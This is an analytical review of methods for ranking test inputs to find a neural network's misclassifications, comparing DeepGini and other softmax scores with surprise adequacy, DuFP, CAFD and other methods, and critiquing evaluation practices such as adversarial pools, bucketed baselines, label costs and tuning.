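DeepGini and the other three softmax scores did about as well as a random order on all three adversarial pools, probably because the pools contain many confident mistakes. Two of the five attacks, BIM and PGD, take many small steps and usually continue after the prediction has changed, which can give the wrong class a very high probability. But Feng and colleagues also used BIM, so the result doesn't depend only on the choice of attack. It also depends on the number of steps and the size of the permitted change.

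Threshold coverage ranked ordinary clothing images far worse than chance, but it came second on the adversarial clothing pool and beat DuFP on the adversarial house numbers. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacks happen to activate rare internal states. A tester who saw only the adversarial results might use threshold coverage on a pool of ordinary images, where it could do worse than chance.

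A pool used by Zhang and colleagues shows how this can happen. Half of its 10,000 digits were adversarial, and the network misclassified 4,994 digits in total. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 1.3%, so only about 66 of the failures should come from the ordinary half. Almost 99% of the failures were therefore adversarial images, and finding failures was nearly the same task as detecting attacks. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns that success at detecting unusual inputs does not reliably predict success at detecting misclassified ones.

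A few adversarial pools can also account for most of an average improvement. DuFP's APFD was on average 5.9% higher than DeepGini's over 18 pools, but the three adversarial pools in the table contribute 4.0 of those 5.9 percentage points. Over the other 15 pools, the average improvement was 2.2%, or 1.8 points of APFD.

The remedy is to report results for each kind of pool separately, state the attack settings, and base the main comparison on data similar to what the model will receive in use. Few papers have such data. Of the 26 papers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 11 used adversarial inputs, 8 used corrupted inputs, and only 2 used natural shifts, such as reviews from a different source. None changed the class proportions. This omission may favour the softmax scores, because *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) lists a change in class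 proportions as a setting where confidence can be misleading.

### Surprise scores turned into buckets

A competing method can also lose because researchers test it in a weak form. For example, the obvious way to order inputs by surprise adequacy is to put the highest scores first. Some papers instead divide the range of scores into equal buckets and treat each bucket as a target to cover, as neuron coverage does with each neuron.

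Suppose six inputs have surprise scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9, with one bucket for scores up to 1 and another for higher scores. Ordering by raw score puts the inputs with 1.9, 1.8 and 1.6 first. Additional ordering on the buckets first takes one input from each. No remaining input covers a new bucket, so the other four follow in random order.

With 1,000 buckets, the method can order at most 1,000 inputs. Feng and colleagues found that DSA had covered every bucket it could after 531 of the 10,000 ordinary digits, which left about 95% of the pool without a meaningful order. The rescaled APFD was 0.658. Adding adversarial images increased the pool to 49,705 inputs. DSA then covered every bucket it could after 974 inputs, and the score fell to 0.490. Some of that fall must be due to the larger pool, because the method ordered only 2% of it.

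Weiss and Tonella tested both forms. Raw DSA scored 92.48% on ordinary digits, and the bucketed version scored roughly 65%. DeepGini scored 98.22%, so its lead over DSA is about 6 points with raw scores and 33 with buckets. (Elsewhere the paper calls the bucketed version only "mildly inferior", which doesn't fit a gap of 27 points, but the result from Feng and colleagues supports the lower figure.)

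Li and colleagues cite Weiss and Tonella for their use of surprise but tested only the bucketed form. Their DSA scored between 49.3% and 50.5% in all 15 settings for which they report a result, no better than a random order. On ordinary clothing images it scored 49.3%, while the raw version scored 76.7% for Weiss and Tonella on different networks. DuFP's reported improvement of 54.5% over DSA is therefore an improvement over a random order, and it doesn't show how DuFP compares with raw DSA, the form with which Zhang and colleagues found the most failures.

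Buckets favour every method that competes with surprise, including the softmax scores. Errors in the code can have the same effect. In the DeepGini experiments, top-k coverage scored 0.023 on ordinary digits, almost the reverse of a perfect ordering. This measure had covered all it could after at most 86 inputs. A random order for the rest would have given about 0.5, so something other than chance must have ordered them. Weiss and Tonella, who wrote their own code without consulting the original, measured 0.4975 for the same type of coverage.

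Researchers can avoid both problems by using the strongest published form of each competing method and checking that their code reproduces a published score. If a competing method scores close to a random order, or far below it, they should investigate before counting the result as a win for the new method.

### Information and labels that only one side has

The softmax scores use less information than most competing methods. The table shows which competing method to compare a new method with to test whether the new one makes good use of the extra information.

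| Information used | Examples | Competitor to add |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | DeepGini, margin | Another softmax score |
| Features of the other inputs in the pool | Nearest-neighbour smoothing | A simpler average over the same neighbours |
| Labelled training data | DATIS, DuFP, CAFD | A simple nearest-neighbour score or regression on the same data |
| Labelled test inputs or another model | TestRank, MetaSel | A small regression on the same labels and model outputs |

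A method can fairly use more information than an uncertainty baseline does. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues designed MetaSel for fine-tuned models because general methods ignore the original model, which a team testing a fine-tuned model already has. But if MetaSel beats DeepGini, the extra information may explain the lead, and a much simpler method with the same information might do as well. The MetaSel experiments partly address this by including two other methods that learn from labelled inputs.

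The DuFP and CAFD tests both include DATIS, which also uses the features and labels of the training data. For CAFD, however, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report no results for a regression that learns from the same training mistakes using only the softmax probabilities. Comparing CAFD with this regression would show how much the distance and concept features add to a simple learned score.

A comparison should separately count the labels used to train a ranker, because they come out of the labelling budget that the ranking is supposed to save. Suppose a team can pay for 500 labels in a pool of 10,000 inputs, and the model misclassifies 5% of the pool. A learned ranker needs 300 labelled inputs for training. If the team chooses those 300 at random, it will find about 15 failures among them and have 200 labels left for the inputs ranked highest.

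| | DeepGini | Learned ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from 300 training labels | none needed | 15 |
| Failures in the first 200 ranked inputs | 80 | 110 |
| Failures in the next 300 ranked inputs | 70 | no labels left |
| Total from 500 labels | 150 | 125 |

A paper that compares the two rankings at 200 labels would report that the learned ranker finds more failures, 110 to DeepGini's 80. But this team would find 135 failures with DeepGini, 25 more than with the learned ranker. The learned ranker would match that total only if 67.5% of the 200 inputs it selects were failures.

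In general, let $b$ be the whole budget, $m$ the number of training labels, $e$ the model's error rate and $D(b)$ the number of failures that the simple score finds with the whole budget. The learned ranker then needs a hit rate of at least

$$h = \frac{D(b) - e\,m}{b - m}$$

The team can lower this threshold by training on the top 300 inputs of DeepGini's ranking instead of a random sample. If 108 of those are failures, the ranker needs to find only 42 more with its 200 labels, a hit rate of 21%. But it then learns almost entirely from uncertain inputs, so it may learn little about the mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.

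Labels the team already has don't count against its labeling budget. If the 300 labels come from testing an earlier version of the model, the team can spend all 500 new ones on the ranking, and comparing the methods at equal budgets is fair. A paper should state how many labels each method used and whether a typical team would already have them.

### Tuning and missing competitors

Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than tuning its competitors. The DuFP and CAFD papers describe their choices openly.

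| | DuFP | CAFD |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of the new method | Weight and neighbour share chosen with labelled training data | Features and type of model chosen in a preliminary study |
| Settings of the competitors | Values recommended in earlier papers | Defaults in the original code |
| Networks | One ready-made network for each of six datasets | One newly trained network for each of three datasets |

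Both papers present standard settings as a way to keep the comparison fair. These settings stop researchers from choosing bad ones for a competing method, but they also leave that method untuned. Li and colleagues could have used the same labelled training data to choose the number of neighbours for smoothing or the share of features that FAST removes.

Tuning matters most when leads are small. For ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues set DuFP's weight to 0.01 instead of the usual 0.2, and DuFP then led the margin score by 0.3 to 0.6 points of APFD on the three pools. The margin score has no settings to tune, and a tester who used DuFP with its usual weight might see no lead.

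For CAFD, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried many combinations of features with several types of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and kept the combination that revealed the most faults. To save time, they did this on a limited number of datasets and networks, but they don't say whether these overlapped with the three in the main tests.

If the datasets used to choose a version of the method overlapped with those used to test it, the choice would inflate the result. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each measured score has a typical chance error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will appear about 3.7 points better than it is, on average. Versions tested on the same inputs share much of their error, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still account for part of CAFD's average lead of 4.8 points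 over the second-best method. Choosing the version on one group of datasets and testing it on another removes this inflation.

The choice of methods to compare matters as much as their settings. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) trace many omissions to the separate research fields that work on detecting failures, each of which evaluates methods in its own way and leaves out relevant competitors or types of failure. When they tested methods from all these fields together, a simple softmax score did best overall.

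Li and colleagues compare DuFP with 23 other methods, including all four softmax scores, and they justify most of their omissions well. TDPR, for example, needs training checkpoints, which did not come with the ready-made networks. Li and colleagues omit LOF for a weaker reason, that nobody has fully explored it for prioritisation. LOF is a standard method that finds outliers by comparing how densely packed the data are around different points. DuFP's atypicality score also uses local density, so LOF would have been an informative comparison.

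Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left surprise adequacy, neuron coverage and ATS out of the CAFD tests because they had ranked low in earlier papers. They left out DeepGD because it takes too long on large datasets. The second reason is sound, since RTS took 29 hours to rank the ImageNet pool and DeepGD takes more than three times as long.

Poor results in earlier papers are a weaker reason to leave out a method, because they may come from bucketed scores or unsuitable pools. Once several papers omit a method for this reason, nobody checks whether the original result was fair. The CAFD tests also leave out the method by Demir and colleagues, which most often came second in the same group's MetaSel tests. Training five extra networks on ImageNet would have taken a lot of compute, but the paper does not give this as the reason.

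Leaving out a strong competitor favours the new method. Softmax scores take too little computation for running time to justify omitting them, and Weiss and Tonella urge researchers to include even the simplest softmax score. If a stronger competitor is too slow for the largest dataset, researchers can still test it on a smaller one.

### Averages over different experiments, and single networks

Some methods do not run on every network, so their averages cover fewer experiments. Li and colleagues report that DuFP improved on DeepGini by an average of 5.9% across 18 settings, and on PRIMA by 7.7% across nine, because PRIMA's code did not work with the networks for text and ImageNet-100. On the nine settings that both DeepGini and PRIMA completed, DuFP improved on DeepGini by 9.9%. PRIMA therefore looks stronger than DeepGini on the settings they share, although DeepGini looks stronger in the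 overall averages.

Averages of percentage improvements can also mislead, because a gain of 5 points counts as 10% over a score of 50 but only 5.6% over a score of 90. The average APFD values for the nine shared settings give a clearer comparison.

| Settings | DeepGini | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| Six nominal and corrupted pools | 77.0 | 73.5 |
| Three adversarial pools | 50.5 | 58.1 |

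DeepGini and PRIMA are practically tied overall. DeepGini is better on nominal and corrupted pools, and PRIMA is better on adversarial ones, so a tester needs to know which kind of pool to expect to choose between them. Averaging methods over different settings favours whichever one missed the hardest settings. Comparing methods only on the settings that all of them completed avoids this.

Results from a single trained network can favour the new method or the baselines by chance. Li and colleagues used existing networks without further training, which they say ensures a fair comparison. This prevents them from training a network that happens to suit DuFP, but it does not show whether DuFP would keep its small leads on a second network trained in the same way.

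The CAFD tests also used one network per dataset. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for CAFD's lead over every competitor, but if each of the three networks counts once, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/2^3$, or 0.125, even when CAFD wins on all three. The reported values must therefore come from counting different budgets on the same network as separate evidence. The remedy is to train several networks per dataset and check whether CAFD leads on all of them.

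### A protocol for comparing methods

A tester can follow these steps on a labelled pool from an earlier project, and a reviewer can turn them into questions about a paper's setup and results.

1. **Decide in advance.** Choose the goal, the measure, the labelling budget and one softmax score before seeing any results. Picking the best of four scores afterwards favours the baseline, just as picking the best version of a new method favours that method.
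2. **Choose the main pool.** Use ordinary data or, better, data from the setting where the model will work. Report corrupted and adversarial pools separately. For adversarial pools, give the attack settings and the typical top probability on the attacked images that became failures. If it is around 0.5, the pool favours the softmax scores, and if it is close to 1, the pool works against them.
3. **List the information each method needs.** Include training data, activations, other models and labels. Add a simple competitor that uses the same information as the new method.
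4. **Charge for labels.** Subtract from a method's budget any labels that the team would have to buy for training or tuning, and credit the method with the failures those labels reveal.
5. **Check the competitors.** Use the strongest published form of each one and reproduce at least one published score. Run a random order on the same pool as a control.
6. **Tune every method equally.** Give each method with adjustable settings the same validation data and the same number of trials. Keep the labels of the test pool out of these choices.
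7. **Repeat the training.** Run all methods on at least five newly trained networks per dataset and report the result for each network. Five wins out of five give a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, while four out of four give only 0.06.
8. **Average over shared settings.** Include only the experiments that every method completed, and report the difference in points or failures as well as in per cent. Then leave out the pool with the largest gain and calculate the average again. If most of the lead disappears, limit the claim to pools of that kind.
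9. **Compare the gain with its cost.** Convert the lead into extra failures, or extra faults, at the team's own budget. If a new method finds 43 failures with 100 labels and DeepGini finds 40, the team has to decide whether three more failures justify the preparation. Labelling about eight more inputs from DeepGini's ranking would reveal the same number if its hit rate stayed near 40%.

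## What the large comparisons found

Four studies published between 2022 and 2026 each ran at least a dozen methods on the same models and pools. They use different data, measures and selection methods, and some of their results conflict.

### The four softmax scores against 35 other methods

Feng and colleagues had compared DeepGini with coverage and surprise methods, but not with other softmax scores. In 2022, Weiss and Tonella included those scores in a comparison of 39 methods: 24 versions of neuron coverage, 10 of surprise adequacy, Monte Carlo dropout and the four softmax scores. They report 32,200 trained models, but nearly all are copies from the retraining experiment. The rankings come from 400 networks, 100 for each of four tasks.

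The table gives APFD in per cent. The last two columns show the best surprise and coverage results in the paper's main table.

| Pool | Four softmax scores | Best surprise score | Best coverage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 98.2 | 92.5 | 56.9 |
| Digits, with corrupted images | 87.3–88.6 | 69.7 | 70.4 |
| Clothing, ordinary | 86.0–86.4 | 76.7 | 50.5 |
| Clothing, with corrupted images | 71.8–72.5 | 71.5 | 59.6 |
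| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 70.6–71.0 | 61.2 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-10, with corrupted images | 68.5–69.0 | 57.9 | 50.8 |
| Film reviews, ordinary | 73.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| Film reviews, with corrupted text | 68.9 | 65.2 | 54.0 |

The other three softmax scores stayed within 0.81 points of DeepGini on every pool. Only Monte Carlo dropout ever ranked above all four, on the corrupted pools of digits and clothing. DeepGini's advantage over coverage and surprise therefore had little to do with its formula, since a simpler score, one minus the top probability, did just as well.

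After these results, beating coverage or surprise was no longer enough for a new method to count as progress, because any softmax score could do the same. Weiss and Tonella ask researchers to compare new methods with the simplest scores and to explain why they expect the new methods to do better.

The study is limited to tasks with at most ten classes. APFD scores the whole ordering, so the results don't show how many failures a team would find with its first 100 labels. Weiss and Tonella also warn against trusting softmax scores blindly in other applications, partly because adversarial inputs can easily fool them. The study predates most of the methods that now compete with DeepGini.

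### The newer methods on 18 pools

In the September 2026 paper that introduced DuFP, Li and colleagues compared it with 22 existing methods, including many of those newer ones. They used a nominal, a corrupted and an adversarial pool for each of six datasets. They ranked the methods by APFD on each pool, with 1 as the best rank, and then averaged the ranks.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| DuFP | 1.2 |
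| Margin, entropy | 5.8 |
| PRIMA (nine pools only) | 5.8 |
| DeepGini, nearest-neighbour smoothing | 6.3 |
| One minus the top probability | 6.7 |
| DATIS, ranking stage only | 7.9 |
| FAST | 8.3 |
| ATS | 9.2 |
| CertPri (nine pools only) | 10.3 |
| RTS (nine pools only) | 10.6 |

Li and colleagues call it unexpected that the newer methods showed no consistent advantage over the classic scores, even though the newer methods generally need more information and computation. On three of the six nominal pools, the best softmax score beat every method except DuFP. On the other three, a different newer method came out ahead each time (PRIMA on clothing, CertPri on house numbers and DATIS on the DBPedia texts), so a tester could not have known in advance which one to pick.

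The results for FAST and smoothing contradict the papers that introduced them. Chen and colleagues reported that FAST beat DeepGini on all eight of their nominal pools, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. In this comparison, FAST scored below DeepGini on all six nominal pools, by 0.3 points on DBPedia and 6.3 on ImageNet-100. Smoothing trailed DeepGini on five of the six, by up to 3.0 points, and led by 0.1 on ImageNet-100. It added 3 to 7 points on the adversarial images of clothing, CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

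The settings may explain part of this, since neither method was tuned to the new networks. Careless testing of FAST is a less likely explanation, because Jialuo Chen, who helped develop FAST, also co-wrote the DuFP paper. The simplest explanation is that gains of a few points on one set of networks often don't carry over to another.

DuFP had the highest APFD on 14 pools and came second on four. The table shows its lead, in points of APFD, over the best-performing softmax score on the same pool.

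| Dataset | Nominal | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 3.5 | 1.2 | 14.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| House numbers | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| AGNews (news texts) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia texts) | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 2.2 | 1.3 | 6.4 |

The lead is positive in every cell, even though the baseline is the best of four softmax scores, picked after the results were known, which slightly favours it. But the two very large leads come from adversarial images, on which the softmax scores did no better than a random order. On nominal and corrupted pools, the average lead is below two points.

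APFD depends on the average position of the failures, so a one-point lead means the failures come earlier by 1% of the pool on average. DuFP moved the average failure forward by about 100 places out of 10,000 on the nominal CIFAR-10 pool, by 18 out of 5,000 on ImageNet-100, and by about 3,300 out of 70,000 on DBPedia.

The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation for the DBPedia result. DuFP estimates densities from labelled training inputs, and DBPedia has 40,000 of them per class. DATIS, which also uses training labels, did well on the same pool. But on AGNews, which has 30,000 per class, DuFP gained only 1.2 points and DATIS did worse than every softmax score.

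For a team with a small budget, the number of failures near the top of the ranking matters more than their average position. Li and colleagues plot TRC against the budget for the nominal pools, and DuFP's curve is usually the highest. However, the plots average all the uncertainty methods, including FAST and smoothing, into one curve, so they don't show how far DuFP is ahead of the best softmax score when a team can label only 1% of the pool.

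### Failures found with at most 200 labels

Zhang and colleagues directly tested small labeling budgets in 22 classification settings and 8 settings where a network predicts a steering angle. On the classifiers, DSA found the most failures, averaging 105 from 125 labels, compared with 59 for DeepGini. DSA was in the statistically best group in 21 of the 22 settings, all except the smallest digit network, where DeepGini and entropy led.

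The overall averages hide a large difference between tasks. Grouping the paper's results by type of data gives these average numbers of failures from 125 labels.

| Settings | Random choice | DeepGini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits (3) | 4 | 61 | 61 |
| Digits with corrupted, adversarial or other shifted data (4) | 22 | 78 | 104 |
| Android apps, harmless or malicious (7) | 5 | 43 | 113 |
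| Reviews, positive or negative (8) | 26 | 64 | 116 |

The two methods tied on ordinary digits, much as they had in Byun and colleagues' 2019 study. DSA's lead comes from shifted data and, most of all, from the two-class tasks. The most extreme case is a pool of 16,000 apps, some of them from 2019 and therefore newer than the training data. The classifier was correct on 96.4% of the pool, leaving about 580 failures. At every budget, all the apps DSA chose were among those failures. With 125 labels, random choice found about 5 failures and DeepGini found 46.5.

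On the steering task, where softmax scores and DSA do not apply, plain neuron coverage found the most failures, 66 against 38 for random choice. On the classifiers, it found fewer than 9, while random choice found almost 16. The steering counts are inflated because Zhang and colleagues average them over 11 error thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees, and at a threshold of 0 practically every prediction counts as a failure. This adds about 11 failures to every method's score, so the corrected contrast is closer to 55 against 27. The correction strengthens the case for coverage on this task, but that case rests on a single kind of driving data.

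### Inputs that are uncertain but correct

On the reviews, DeepGini found between 60 and 69 failures from 125 labels in all eight settings, whether the reviews were ordinary, corrupted or adversarial. One would expect this from any softmax score on a two-class task, because the highest-ranked inputs have a top probability just above 0.5. If that probability is accurate, the network gets about half of them wrong, which would be about 62 of the 125.

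The other half of the labels goes to inputs that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence. Hu and colleagues examined this weakness in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2023). According to Zhang and colleagues, the study used new, ordinary images, including correctly classified, low-confidence ones, to challenge methods for finding failures and estimating accuracy.

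Such images can greatly reduce the number of failures a team finds. Suppose the 200 most uncertain inputs in a pool of 10,000 include 80 failures, a hit rate of 40%. The team then adds 300 images that the network classifies correctly, with softmax scores like those of the top 200. The uncertain group now has 500 inputs but still only 80 failures, so if the team labels 200 of them, it will find about 32 failures. The hit rate has fallen to 16%, although the network has not changed and its accuracy on the larger pool is slightly higher.

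No softmax score can separate the added images from the failures, because the two groups have similar probabilities. A method that uses other information might, so these pools are a useful test for methods such as DATIS and DuFP, whose advantage should grow when many uncertain predictions are correct. But these pools can also be as one-sided as adversarial pools. A researcher who fills a pool with uncertain but correct images has chosen data on which softmax scores must do badly, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary pools unless such images are common there.

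### Language models that classify code

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, with a few text datasets. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated earlier experiments with language models that classify program code. They used 17 fine-tuned models for three tasks:

- clone detection, which asks whether two pieces of code do the same thing
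- vulnerability detection, which asks whether a piece of code has a security flaw
- technical debt prediction, which looks for code that its own developers have marked as needing improvement.

The study combines seven scores (the four softmax scores, DSA, LSA and MDSA) with 12 sampling methods, and also includes random selection. In most of the 12 methods, a higher score makes an input more likely to be selected, but none simply takes the highest-scoring inputs. The results therefore show how useful a score is for guiding sampling, not what labelling inputs in order of score would find.

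The table gives the number of failures found by labeling 200 inputs sampled with DeepEST. DeepEST and a similar weighted method, RHC-Sampling, were the best overall at finding failures.

| Score | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 41 | 77 | 80 |
| One minus the top probability | 76 | 95 | 102 |
| One minus the margin | 77 | 95 | 102 |
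| DeepGini | 71 | 95 | 103 |
| Entropy | 69 | 95 | 84 |
| DSA | 88 | 75 | 119 |
| LSA | 63 | 77 | 106 |

(The paper labels these figures as medians, but the row for random choice matches the average error rates of the models, so they appear to be averages.)

As with image classifiers, DeepEST and RHC-Sampling were strong at finding failures and worked well with the softmax scores as guidance. Over all models and budgets, the margin and the top probability ranked first among the seven scores. Asgari and colleagues also tested budgets from 50 to 800 labels and found that the order of the methods changed little.

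The gains over random choice are smaller than on images, mainly because most of these models are poor. The technical debt models misclassify between 25% and 58% of their data, so random choice already finds many failures. The value of a good score is easier to see on one clone detection model, which has 99% accuracy. With RHC-Sampling, the top-probability score found about 83 failures on average, and the middle half of the results spanned only 4 failures. DSA found more, 97 on average, but the middle half spanned 78, so a team that used DSA on a new model could have found many more or many fewer failures than average.

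DSA's lead on technical debt may come partly from a weakness in the other scores. Seven of the nine models for this task can assign several labels to one piece of code, so their probabilities need not sum to 1. If a model gives two labels a probability of 0.95 each, the margin between them is zero, and the prediction counts as maximally uncertain even though the model is confident about both labels. The same prediction has a DeepGini score of −0.81, although the score can't fall below 0 for ordinary softmax probabilities.

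The findings on accuracy estimation carried over less well to code. On images, random choice had often been among the best methods. On code, two methods that divide the pool into groups by score and sample at random within each group did modestly better, with typical errors of 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 to 3.4 for random choice. The study also tests DeepEST fairly by applying the correction for unequal chances, which Zhang and colleagues had omitted. DeepEST's error was then 5 to 10 points, far below the 23 points they reported but still well above that of random choice.

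### The conflict over DSA

DSA is the method on which the comparisons disagree most. It lost to DeepGini on all eight pools for Weiss and Tonella, found almost twice as many failures for Zhang and colleagues, and won on two of three code tasks while doing slightly worse than random choice on the third. (The near-random DSA scores in the DuFP paper come from sorting the scores into buckets, so they don't bear on the question.)

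**The choice of measure** could account for much of the gap. Weiss and Tonella scored the whole ordering with APFD, while Zhang and colleagues counted failures among the first 200 inputs at most, except on one film-review network. A method can rank inputs very well at the top of the list and only moderately well below it. On the film-review network, Zhang and colleagues used 500 to 1,000 labels, and DSA found 610 failures from an average of 750. The pool of 25,000 reviews has about 3,110 failures. If the other 2,500 were scattered at random over the rest of the list, APFD would be about 58%. Weiss and Tonella measured 66% for DSA on ordinary film reviews, so their result is compatible with a very high hit rate at the top. They did not report hit rates for small budgets, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

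The data can explain only some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues included adversarial inputs and newer Android apps, which Weiss and Tonella did not use. But both studies tested handwritten digits and film reviews, and both used a transformer, a common design for language models, on the reviews. DSA still trailed DeepGini by 7 points of APFD in one study, and found 119 failures in the other, where DeepGini found 63.

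**The formula** also varies. Kim and colleagues, who defined DSA, measure the second distance from the nearest training input of the predicted class. Asgari and colleagues write the formula with both distances measured from the new input. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, the outlier R had the highest DSA score, at 0.57. With the second formula, R scores 0.36, and Q, which lies between the classes, scores highest, at 0.67. The two versions can choose different inputs, so results for one may not apply to the other.

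The choice of **layer** may also explain the conflicting results, because it strongly affects how well surprise detects unusual inputs. Zhang and colleagues leave such details to their published code, and nobody has compared the layers used in the conflicting studies. Random variation in training seems a weaker explanation, since DSA varied little across retrained copies of the same digit network.

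The class label most needs checking, because DSA should use the class that the network predicts for a new input. If a program used the true class instead, a misclassified input would usually lie far from the training inputs of its true class and get a high score. Failures would then rank near the top only because the program already had the true labels.

Some of the results fit this pattern. In 12 of the 15 two-class settings, at least 92% of the inputs that DSA chose were failures. Zhang and colleagues attribute DSA's success to its ability to find inputs close to the boundary between classes. But on a two-class task, a network should correctly classify about half of the inputs near its own boundary, as DeepGini's results on the reviews illustrate, so closeness to the boundary can't produce a failure rate above 90%.

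Other evidence counts against a mix-up of labels. Weiss and colleagues checked that their code, which uses predicted classes, was functionally equivalent to the original program. Zhang and colleagues say that they followed the original papers closely and used public code. On the smallest digit network, 36% of DSA's choices were failures, compared with 55% of DeepGini's, which would be surprising if the program had used the true classes. The result could also conceivably reflect a real signal. New malicious apps might resemble harmless ones so closely that the network confidently misclassifies whole groups of them, while the internal activations they produce still look unusual.

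Anyone with the published code could test whether the program used the pool's true labels by deleting them before computing DSA and checking whether the scores change. If the scores stay the same, DSA could be used to improve the film-review network without any new labels. Of DSA's 750 choices, 610 were failures, so reversing the network's answer on all 750 would correct 610 predictions and spoil 140, raising accuracy by almost two percentage points.
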